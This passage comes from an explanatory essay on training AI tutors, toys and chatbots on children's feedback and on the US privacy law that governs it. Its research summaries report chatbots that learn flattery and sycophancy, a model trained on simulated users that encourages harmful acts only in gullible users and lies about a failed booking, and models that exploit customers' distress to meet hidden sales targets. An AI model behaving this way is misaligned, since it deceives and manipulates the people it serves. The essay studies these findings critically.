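reward = 0.4 × (mood + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

Mood ranged from −100 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 100. The robot also recorded whether the child's last answer was right and could use this to choose its response, but correctness did not affect the reward. The robot could get the full reward of 100 when a child smiled over a wrong answer, but it got 52 if she frowned over a right one with a mood of −20 and an engagement of 60.

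The researchers analysed data from 18 of the 34 children. They left out seven who had completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and didn't follow the robot's spoken directions. Between the first session and the last, average mood rose by 7 points among the nine children whose robot adapted to them and fell by 18 points among the nine whose robot didn't. The robot therefore seems to have achieved what it was rewarded for, at least in this small group.

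The children learned some Spanish words, mainly those they heard most often, but a cartoon toucan on a tablet taught the words, and the robot only encouraged the children. Gordon and colleagues did not report whether the children with the adaptive robot learned more. Their reason for rewarding mood was sensible, since a discouraged child may stop paying attention even if a program chooses her exercises well, but a child's good mood doesn't show how much she has learned.

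Feedback from an adult doesn't guarantee that children learn either. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019), a psychology PhD student taught a robot to tutor children aged 8 to 10 at two schools in Plymouth, England. The children played a touchscreen game about food webs, in which they had to keep ten animals alive by dragging them to the right food. The robot suggested actions to the PhD student, such as encouraging the child or moving a mouse closer to some wheat, and carried them out unless she cancelled them. She could also choose actions herself, and the robot learned from all her decisions.

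She supervised the robot with 25 children. It then worked alone with another 25, and with a third 25 it only gave instructions. Children in the first two groups found more correct pairs of animal and food while playing than children in the third. But all three groups improved about equally on the knowledge tests, by 11 to 14 per cent of the marks they could still gain, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference between them by nearly seven to one.

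The robot had copied much of the student's timing and choice of advice, and her advice helped children play the game. Senft and colleagues had expected it to raise test scores too. The rounds lasted only a couple of minutes, so a difference in scores had little time to appear. Still, the result supports engineers who want to reward measured outcomes instead of judgements, whether children's or adults'.

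### Better practice, worse exams

The best evidence on whether pupils notice when a tutor isn't helping them comes from an experiment with teenagers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave maths pupils at a Turkish high school access to chatbots based on GPT-4. Nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's maths.

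In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Classes differed only in how they practised. Some used their textbooks and notes, some also had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a guarded version. The guarded chatbot had the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes from teachers, and it was instructed to give hints but never the full answer. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of the three kinds of practice, and the school had already placed pupils in those classes at random.

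| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded chatbot | 65% | 32% |

(The chatbot rows add the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average for textbooks.) The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, though allowing for chance, the loss could have been anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent. The guarded chatbot more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

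A longer working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports how much pupils thought they had learned and how well they thought they had done, which the researchers asked after each exam. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did worse than the textbook group but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Pupils who had used the guarded one thought they had done better than the textbook group, but they hadn't. Both groups were willing to give up more exam time than the textbook group in exchange for a chatbot's help, about two minutes more for the plain-chatbot group and nearly four for the guarded group.

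Neither chatbot learned from the pupils' opinions, so the experiment tests those opinions as a measure of learning, not as a training signal. They failed as a measure in the most important case, because a company that compared the plain chatbot with textbooks by asking pupils would have found no sign of harm.

Engagement was a somewhat better guide. Pupils spent about two minutes longer per session with the guarded chatbot than with the plain one, and sent it more messages. A company choosing between them by time spent would have picked the less harmful one. But it would also have concluded that its product was working, although pupils with textbooks did just as well in the exam.

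The most common opening message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 got the practice problems right about half the time, and its mistakes lowered practice scores. But on practice problems where its reasoning was often wrong, pupils did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. They also seemed no better at catching arithmetic errors than reasoning errors, though they knew arithmetic well. Bastani and colleagues conclude that many pupils were copying. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, so the copied answers would be better, but pupils wouldn't learn more from copying them.

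Microsoft (2025), in a review of research on generative AI in formal education, notes that people first studied the benefits of these tools in industry, mainly as gains in productivity. A finished spreadsheet gives an office worker what she needs, but a schoolchild given the answer to a fractions problem still lacks what the exercise was for, because the answer matters only as evidence that she could find it herself.

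Newer research mostly points to giving away answers as the problem. FutureEd's *From the Field* (2026) reports on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 paper about maths students, and counts it among growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. More encouragingly, *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) found that AI-supported mentoring could help disadvantaged students manage their own studying. The mentoring was designed to focus on strategy and reflection without supplying answers.

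There is less evidence about primary pupils. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* (2026) describes one study in which they did better on word problems with a ChatGPT-based system that adapted its help to each child. The paper treats the result as promising but too narrow to generalise, and suggests that younger pupils may be especially likely to accept what a chatbot tells them. Given the Turkish experiment, better scores with a chatbot's help are weak evidence of learning at any age, so studies of younger children also need to test them without the chatbot.

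### Why a longer session can be worth less

People can approve of something that doesn't benefit them because they don't realise it hurts them, as with the pupils who copy, or because they do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

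In their mathematical model, every user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. After each item, such as a video or a post, the impulsive self continues straight to the next with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.

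Let v be the average value of an item that the reflective self wants, and W the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing in that time. If the service is worth opening at all, it follows that

average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term comes from items the user wants, and the second from items she goes on to after she has had enough.

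Suppose a ten-year-old watches short science videos. Each video is worth 2 to her while she still wants to watch, and the time it takes is worth 1. If q is 0.9 and her impulsive self never takes over, she watches ten videos on average and her net benefit is 10. If q is 0.8 and p is 5/6, she also watches ten on average, but she wanted only five of them, so her net benefit is zero. The company's records look the same in both cases.

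Now the company makes the videos more gripping, and p rises to 0.9. She watches 14 videos on average, and her benefit falls to −4. Her reflective self would be better off if she never opened the app. This is how the model explains why some people use a service more and more and then abruptly delete their accounts. An adult can delete her account on her own, but a ten-year-old may need a parent to take the tablet away.

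Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy. It still makes mistakes because it treats time spent as a sign of benefit. They accept that for some content, more time does mean more benefit, and the extra minutes that the Turkish pupils spent with the guarded chatbot might be an example. They suggest that companies use other data, even in small amounts, to find out which kind of content they are serving. For instance, a company could ask a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed.

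That question would help with the girl who watched five videos too many, because she knows she did. It would not have helped the pupils who copied answers, because they didn't notice the loss even when researchers asked them after the exam. The model doesn't cover their case either. It equates what users really want with what they prefer on reflection, but a pupil can still want the answer on reflection and be wrong about what it will do for her. Catching that mistake requires evidence other than her opinion, such as a quiz.

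### Hearts and thumbs

Both problems can affect a chatbot that learns from everybody's approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's engineers trained one on heart emojis. Users of the company's chatbot can add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The engineers used a million examples to train a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They counted every reply without a heart as 0, whereas TAMER learns nothing when a person gives no feedback.

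They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction correlated closely (0.95) with how often users gave hearts.

The engineers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety, which were both scored using expert annotators' judgements, were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta tested the versions on randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each.

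| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained alongside the 28 per cent gain, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the bottom row. The gain was also small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128.

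The chatbot said "bye" more often because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so ending conversations earned it more reward. One user typed gibberish several times and got a warm goodbye each time. The chatbot also became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Asking fewer questions would be a serious loss in a tutor, because the guarded chatbot in Turkey worked largely by asking pupils what they had tried so far.

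Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it tended to give justified refusals low scores, because people seldom send a heart after a refusal. The engineers tried, with little success, to filter such cases out of the training data, and relied on the safety score to compensate.

Han and colleagues suggest a better way to combine the scores, in which hearts would count only for replies that had already scored well on helpfulness. The same approach would suit a tutor. Under a weighted sum like Park and colleagues', a sentence that teaches nothing can still be chosen if it is engaging enough. A tutor with a minimum standard would first rule out sentences unlikely to teach the child anything, then choose the one she would enjoy most from the rest. The tutor would still need a way to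 measure learning, but the child's reactions would decide only between sentences that were good for her.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows what can happen when approval outweighs such a standard. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the new signal from users' ratings was among the changes that "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Some testers had noticed before the launch that the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because users in trials had rated it well. The trials were a weak check because they measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win.

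In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users enjoy today and regret next month. It would do less for a pupil who is still satisfied in June with the chatbot that has done her homework since January. (Whether chatbots also learn to manipulate people into approving is a separate question.)

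Nobody outside these companies knows how much of this feedback comes from minors. Han and colleagues don't break down users by age, and OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o episode don't break down ratings by age. Even if minors' share of users were known, their share of the feedback could be very different, because some people react far more often than others. If minors sent 10 per cent of the messages, they would supply a quarter of the hearts if they gave them three times as often as adults, but less than 4 per cent if they gave them a third as often.

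## Whether a learning system changes the child's preferences

A system rewarded for pleasing a child can increase its reward by learning what she likes or by changing her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging them to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up content. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because the reward depends on Alice's satisfaction and the assistant's actions affect her tastes.

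### Building or videos

Suppose a tablet chooses activities for a six-year-old who values a month of building at 6 and a month of videos at 5 (all numbers here are invented). After two months of only videos, her values change permanently to 3 for building and 9 for videos. A year of building is worth 12 × 6 = 72 to her, and a year of videos is worth 2 × 5 + 10 × 9 = 100. A tablet that adds up her satisfaction month by month will therefore choose videos, although she first preferred building.

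By her first values, the year of building scores 72 and the year of videos 60. By her later values, building scores 36 and videos 108. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no plan is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. More data about the girl would make the scores more precise but wouldn't settle which set of preferences should count.

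The arithmetic would be the same if picture books replaced building and chapter books replaced videos. After two months of chapter books, the child would value picture books at 3 and chapter books at 9, and most parents would be delighted. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a different story around the same numbers can make the influence in their own examples look desirable. A formula that uses only the numbers therefore can't classify the shift toward chapter books as good and the shift toward videos as bad.

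### Eight rules for whose preferences count

The paper compares eight rules for choosing a plan. The table applies them to the girl with the tablet, assuming that without it she would split her time evenly between building and videos, and that neither an even split nor extra building would change her tastes.

| Rule | How it judges a plan | Choice for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By her values in each month | Videos |
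| Final | By her values at the end | Videos |
| Initial | By her values at the start | Building |
| Natural shifts | By the values she would have had without the tablet | Building |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but allowing only plans that leave her values as they would have been | Building |
| Myopic | By her satisfaction now, ignoring the future | Building |
| Privileged | By the values that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on who picks |
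| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that every set of her values rates at least as high as having no tablet | An even split |

The real-time and final rules reward the tablet for changing her. The final rule is more dangerous because it leaves out what she felt along the way. Over two months, building scores 12 and videos 10 under the real-time rule, but under the final rule videos already lead by 18 to 12. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings to the final rule, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They class TAMER as real-time, though the version in the French game seems closer to myopic.

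The initial rule gives a sensible answer here only because of when the girl got the tablet. If she had got it after a summer of videos at her cousin's house, a system following the rule would have kept choosing videos for her, however her tastes developed. Serving a person's initial values can also lead them away from those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. An assistant that served his first ambition would encourage him to keep writing.

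The natural-shifts rule requires guessing what the girl would have come to like without the tablet, and it gives the tablet no credit for improving on that. The constrained rule would forbid the chapter books along with the videos. Under the myopic rule, the tablet chose building because it was worth 6 and the first video was worth 5. If that video had been worth 7, the tablet would have chosen videos, even if they soon bored her and she stopped trusting its suggestions. The privileged rule works only if somebody picks the right values, which is also a problem for any paternalistic target.

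ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows a change only if it is better than leaving things as they are by both the girl's first values and her later ones. If she spends a share b of her time building, a month is worth 5 + b by her first values and 9 − 6b by her later ones. Her current even split gives 5.5 and 6. Lowering b makes the month worse by her first values, and raising it makes the month worse by her later ones, so the tablet must leave the split alone. It could still add something new that is better by both, such as a drawing game worth 7 by the first and 8 by the later. This seems a decent rule for a toy, which can leave a child alone when it has nothing clearly better to offer. It suits a school badly, because reading only chapter books also fails the test, scoring 5 against 5.5 by her first values.

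Looking further ahead, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o episode, doesn't reliably help either. A tablet that plans two months ahead chooses building, but one that plans three months ahead chooses videos, which score 19 to building's 18. Carroll and colleagues explain that a longer horizon can reveal harms that develop slowly, such as the distrust that clickbait causes, but it also gives a system time to change people and then benefit from the change.

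### How easily children's tastes and judgements move

The tablet example matters only if exposure can change what children like, and with food it can. In *I don't like it; I never tried it*, Birch and Marlin (1982) gave two-year-olds tastes of unfamiliar cheeses or fruits, some foods up to 20 times and others only a few. When later offered pairs of these foods, the children tended to choose the one they had tasted more often. The study was very small, but many parents rely on the same effect when they keep serving broccoli to a child who dislikes it.

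Making a choice may also create a preference. Silver and colleagues (2020), in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, let infants aged 10 to 20 months crawl to one of two equally attractive blocks. When the infants were then offered the block they had passed over and a new one, they tended to take the new one. The effect disappeared when the experimenters made the first choice for them.

Results like this need careful checking, because a choice can reveal an existing preference as well as create a new one. Suppose an infant already has a slight ranking of three blocks, with every order equally likely, and picks A over B. Her ranking must then be ABC, ACB or CAB. The new block, C, ranks above B in two of these three, so she would choose C over B 67 per cent of the time even if her first choice had changed nothing. Silver and colleagues ran further experiments with 189 infants in all, and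 concluded that neither existing preferences nor the appeal of novelty explained the pattern.

Egan and colleagues had four-year-olds choose between objects without knowing what they were, so that the choices couldn't reflect what the children already liked. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of such methods, calls this approach elegant but finds other weaknesses that make the results hard to interpret. If choosing does change preferences, a toy that asks a child to pick between two songs she likes equally helps create the preference it then records. That would do her little harm, but the toy's maker would be wrong to treat the record purely as evidence of a preference she already had.

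Robots can also sway what children say. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people say which of three lines matches a fourth. On 12 of 18 questions, everyone else in the room gives the same wrong answer aloud before the participant speaks. They tested 60 adults, who answered alone, after three people who were in on the experiment, or after three humanoid robots 58 centimetres tall. Adults made more mistakes after the people gave wrong answers, but the robots had no detectable effect.

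The children were 43 pupils aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, of whom 21 answered alone and 22 with the robots. The University of Plymouth reported that those who answered alone scored 87 per cent and those with the robots scored 75 per cent. When the robots were wrong, 74 per cent of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer, whereas about half would have matched if the children had picked at random between the two wrong lines. On the six questions that the robots got right, the children with the robots did no worse than those who answered alone, so the robots hadn't simply distracted them.

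Vollmer and colleagues had no comparison group of children who answered after other children, so their study can't show whether robots sway a child more or less than her classmates do. The experimenter also introduced the robots by name and treated them like participants, so some pupils may have been deferring to him. Nor does the study show that robots change children's preferences, because a child can name the wrong line without believing her answer, and the length of a line isn't a matter of taste. But a child who gives spoken feedback is also answering in company. If a toy bear says it loves a song and then asks for her opinion, her answer could well partly reflect what the bear said.

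### Models that single out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when some of its users reward bad advice. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as to take drugs or steal. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to act on the urge.

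Even when only 2 per cent of users belonged to this minority, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and to encourage harmful behaviour only in them. Suppose, for example, that most users approve of sound advice 80 per cent of the time and of encouragement 10 per cent of the time, while the susceptible 2 per cent approve of them 30 and 90 per cent of the time. Giving everyone sound advice produces an average approval of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790, and giving everyone encouragement produces only 0.116. Giving most people sound advice and the susceptible users encouragement produces 0.802. If the model can tell the two groups apart, training will push it towards that small gain, but a company watching average approval would hardly notice the difference.

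In another setting, simulated users asked the chatbot whether they should do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It raised its score by changing what users decided to do, much as the tablet did with the videos. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic.

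Their safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could falsely reassure a company. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. But when a booking tool kept failing, a chatbot that had learned to lie about the booking learned to talk the customer out of travelling instead.

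None of the simulated users was a child. A real chatbot could often infer that a user was a child from spelling or a mention of a teacher. If children approve more readily of things that harm them, training on approval would reward the chatbot for treating them differently. This is an inference from simulations, and nobody seems to have tested it yet.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper on a deployed chatbot, describes a team that trained models to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up. The team found much the same biases as in the experiment with heart emojis, including a bias towards flattery. After a failed experiment, the team stopped training the chatbot directly on the predictions and used them only as extra scores for ranking sample replies.

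*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. These signs were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in about 8 per cent of them. Users often sought confirmation of what they already believed, Claude gave it, and they built on its answer. They also rated such conversations more highly than average. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, but most of those who acted on false beliefs it had confirmed went on believing them, so their later ratings would not reveal the harm. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone's values shifted over months.

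A company can also get a chatbot to exploit people without the chatbot learning from feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales target, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen pushed the target, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do so. Customers who said they knew little fared slightly better than those who claimed to know a lot, which is mildly encouraging for children. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the target in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, so this behaviour is avoidable. A toy company that stops learning from children's reactions would still have to keep such instructions out of its toys.

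### AI toys and companions

There is little evidence on how AI products affect what children want over time. In 2025 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner. About a third of the users found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to real friends. A single survey can't show whether companions had changed what these teenagers wanted from friendship or whether teenagers who were unhappy with their friends had turned to companions.

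Much of the public evidence on AI toys comes from adults who test them, as Common Sense Media did. These tests can show that a toy says something alarming, but not what a child wants after six months with it. The storytelling robot in Boston and the Spanish tutor's robot both spent long enough with children to change their tastes, but those studies were about engagement, mood and vocabulary. If a girl smiled more by the end, the robot might have learned her tastes or changed them.

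### Eight weeks that barely moved adults

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against alarm. The study recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

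The covert version had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never encountered the argument. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard it more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and were less willing to keep using it.

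These results count against the idea that a chatbot can quietly change anyone's opinions, but they are weaker evidence about a toy. The tablet's videos are the whole activity and the child gets them every day, so the tablet doesn't have to slip an argument into a conversation about something else. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to be persuasive. Their participants were adults who knew they were in a study. Young children may be less likely to notice a bias, and they can't easily switch to another product.

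AI systems can also persuade people openly. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), AI systems beat champion debaters and raised almost three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. A four-year-old might stop listening to so much information, so a toy's influence on her probably depends more on repetition and affection than on argument.

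### Education and manipulation

Parents, teachers and books constantly change what children want, and children are much better off for it. Carroll and colleagues note that the main purpose of some AI systems, such as educational assistants, is to influence their users. So the change in the girl's preferences can't by itself be the objection to the tablet.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise measures how a model tries to influence people as well as whether it succeeds. This approach works well for a sixteen-year-old, who can check a chatbot's claim that dropping maths would rule out engineering, but badly for a two-year-old,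 who can't inspect reasons for eating broccoli. Her parents change her taste by repetition alone, and people don't usually call that manipulation.

For young children, a better test may be whether adults can justify changing a child's preference without pointing to the new preference. A teacher who gets a girl to love chapter books can show that she now reads harder words and understands longer stories. A company that gets her to love videos may have no justification except that love, which the company itself produced. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning what each person wants, but concedes that a system could shift those wants towards its own goals while seeming to serve the user. It calls this "preference laundering".

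Requiring proof that an influence benefits the child is too strict for families. A father who raises his daughter to support his football team can't show that it does her any good, and he doesn't have to, because parents may share their lives with their children. A toy company doesn't have that right. It also influences thousands of children in the same direction, and if it trains its product on their reactions, it learns which methods work best. Schools influence thousands of children too, but parents can read the curriculum and argue about it, so a company should at least publish which tastes its product encourages and let parents turn that off. It also matters whether children can still choose something else. A girl who has come to love chapter books can still pick up a picture book, but a toy that makes her miserable whenever she puts it down reduces her ability to choose.

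### The experiment nobody has run

Children's tastes change as they grow, so comparing them before and after they use a toy can't show on its own whether the toy changed their preferences. A better experiment would assign children at random to three groups for several months. In the first group, a toy would choose between two harmless kinds of story, say dragons and football, based on each child's reactions. Each child in the second group would get the same stories in the same order as a partner in the first, regardless of her own reactions. The third group would get an even mix.

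Researchers would ask every child to choose between pictures of the stories before the study, at the end, and three months later, each time with the toy out of the room. If children in the second group came to favour the stories they had heard most, exposure would be changing their tastes. If the shift was larger in the first group, the toy's responsiveness would be adding to it. The test at three months would show whether the change lasted.

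To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16/d² children in each group. That is about 120 per group for an effect as large as that of the open conversation about basic income. For an effect as small as the covert one, it is about 14,000 per group, which only a company with a popular toy could easily recruit.

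## What privacy law and product rules allow

When an 11-year-old presses thumbs-down on a hint in a tutoring app, the company can use that feedback to choose her next hint, use it to improve a model that serves all its pupils, or pass it to another firm that trains its own models. American federal law sets different conditions for these three uses, but it sets almost no conditions if the girl is 15.

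The main statute is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces it through a rule that it amended in April 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the binding text and a long commentary in which the agency answers objections and explains how it interprets the text. The commentary isn't binding in the same way, but it comes from the agency that decides whom to take action against.

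COPPA protects children under 13. It applies to services aimed at them, and to any other service that actually knows it is collecting a child's data. A general chatbot may therefore have no COPPA obligations toward an 11-year-old who has lied about her age.

### Three uses of one press

A child's thumbs-down isn't personal information by itself, but under the current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (eCFR), it becomes personal information when a company collects it online and combines it with an identifier, such as the child's full name or tablet serial number. In that case, the company must notify a parent and get the parent's verifiable consent before collecting or using the thumbs-down, even if only to choose the child's next hint.

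Under an exception that suits apps without accounts, a company doesn't need a parent's consent if it collects only a persistent identifier, such as a serial number, and uses it solely to support the service's internal operations, which include personalising content. It is not entirely clear that this covers a stored history of ratings, because ratings linked to a serial number are also personal information. Some commenters asked the FTC to exempt such combinations expressly, at least for data that companies infer, but it kept the old wording. The exception presumably allows some history, since a company could hardly personalise anything without it. An app that collects a child's name needs a parent's consent anyway.

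A second exception covers voice recordings. If a child says "not that one" aloud, an app may act on the recording without consent, provided that it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond to her, and deletes it immediately. The app therefore can't keep the recording for training.

A coalition of state attorneys general wanted the FTC to apply the first exception only to personalisation that users control, such as choosing a layout, and to exclude anything based on what they search for, buy or watch. This is close to the distinction between explicit and implicit feedback. The FTC declined after other commenters objected that the line was unclear and that personalisation by companies can benefit children, for instance in education. An app can therefore use the same exception whether it counts a child's thumbs-down or times how long she looks at a hint.

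Using a child's feedback to train the company's own model is a further use of that data, so the parent must have consented to that too. The binding text doesn't mention training, but it requires the company to tell the parent what data it will collect and how it intends to use the data, and to ask again if that use materially changes. The company may not keep a child's data indefinitely, and it must publish a retention policy that gives its purposes for collecting the data, its business need for keeping the data and a time limit for deletion.

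An advertising trade group asked whether a company could keep children's data to improve its products. In its commentary, the FTC replied that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses each one along with the business need and the time limit. On this reading, one consent can cover both choosing a child's next hint and training a model on the child's reaction to the last one.

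Her father might want the help with fractions but not want her data used for training. The rule gives him no right to choose separately about training when he signs up. He can later refuse any further use of her data and have it deleted, but the company may then end the service. The main limit on the company is a provision that forbids making a child's participation depend on her disclosing more than the activity reasonably requires. Ending her help with fractions because he objects to training seems to breach that provision, though the text doesn't settle the matter.

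Deletion here only requires the company to ensure that nobody can retrieve the information in the normal course of business. Erasing a child's feedback from a log seems to satisfy this, even though a model trained on that feedback would still be influenced by it.

Of the three uses, the rule's text requires separate parental consent only for passing the child's rating to another firm, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The commentary adds that disclosing a child's data to train or develop AI is not integral. The FTC had also proposed a sentence forbidding companies to make access depend on this separate consent, but dropped it to avoid confusion because it considered the practice already prohibited under the rule since 1999. So the father can refuse to let the app pass his daughter's ratings to an AI developer, and she can keep using the app.

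A company that discloses the data also needs stronger proof that it is dealing with a parent, such as a signed form, a payment card, a video call or a face matched to an identity document. If it keeps the data to itself, an email or text message with a follow-up is enough.

Many tutoring apps run on another firm's language model. Sending that firm a child's question to get an answer needs no separate consent, because the app can't work otherwise. But if the firm also trains its own models on the question, it no longer counts as just a service provider, and a separate consent is required. A company that owns both the app and the language model needs only one consent for the same training. This gives large companies an advantage that has little to do with privacy, since the effect on the child is much the same.

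Existing FTC guidance lets schools authorise, in place of parents, the collection of pupils' data for educational purposes. The agency proposed writing this into the rule in 2024, then held back because the Education Department was planning to change its own rules on pupils' records. No provision requires anyone to ask the child, whether a school or a parent gives permission.

### The same press at fifteen

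COPPA covers only children under 13, so no general federal rule requires a company to get consent from a 15-year-old or her parents for any of the three uses. A company doesn't have to promise not to train on pupils' ratings, but the FTC can still pursue unfair or deceptive practices, including breaking such a promise.

Some states fill part of the gap. In California, a company that knows a user is 13, 14 or 15 can't sell her data unless she opts in herself, and exchanging the data for something other than money also counts as a sale. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, covers everyone under 18. A company may process data from users aged 13 to 17 without consent only when strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as providing the service the user asked for. Some internal operations also qualify, but the act excludes research and development from them, so training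 a model on a 15-year-old's ratings appears to need her informed consent. When the company asks for consent, it must make refusing the most prominent option.

For children under 13, the New York act defers to COPPA. A 15-year-old in New York may therefore get a separate choice about training that the parent of an 11-year-old does not. COPPA 2.0, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, would extend COPPA's protections to everyone under 17 and let teenagers consent for themselves.

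### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have sometimes made a company give up software it built with children's data. Three settlements show how far they have gone.

| Case | Main complaint | Penalty | Order about algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without parents' permission | $1.5 million | Destroy any derived from the data |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected pupils' data without valid consent or school authorisation | $6 million, suspended | Delete models and algorithms built on the data |
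| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | Kept children's recordings and failed to honour deletion requests | $25 million | Stop using data that customers asked it to delete |

According to the FTC, the owners of the weight-loss app Kurbo marketed it to children as young as eight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies the Kurbo settlement as the first children's-privacy case to include an order for algorithmic disgorgement. "Disgorgement" is the legal term for giving up what someone gained by breaking the law.

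The FTC's order against Edmodo, which ran an online platform for schools, also banned the company from using pupils' data for advertising or other non-educational purposes and from keeping it for more than a year. The FTC suspended the fine because Edmodo couldn't pay it, but the order to delete models could still matter to anyone who hoped to buy them.

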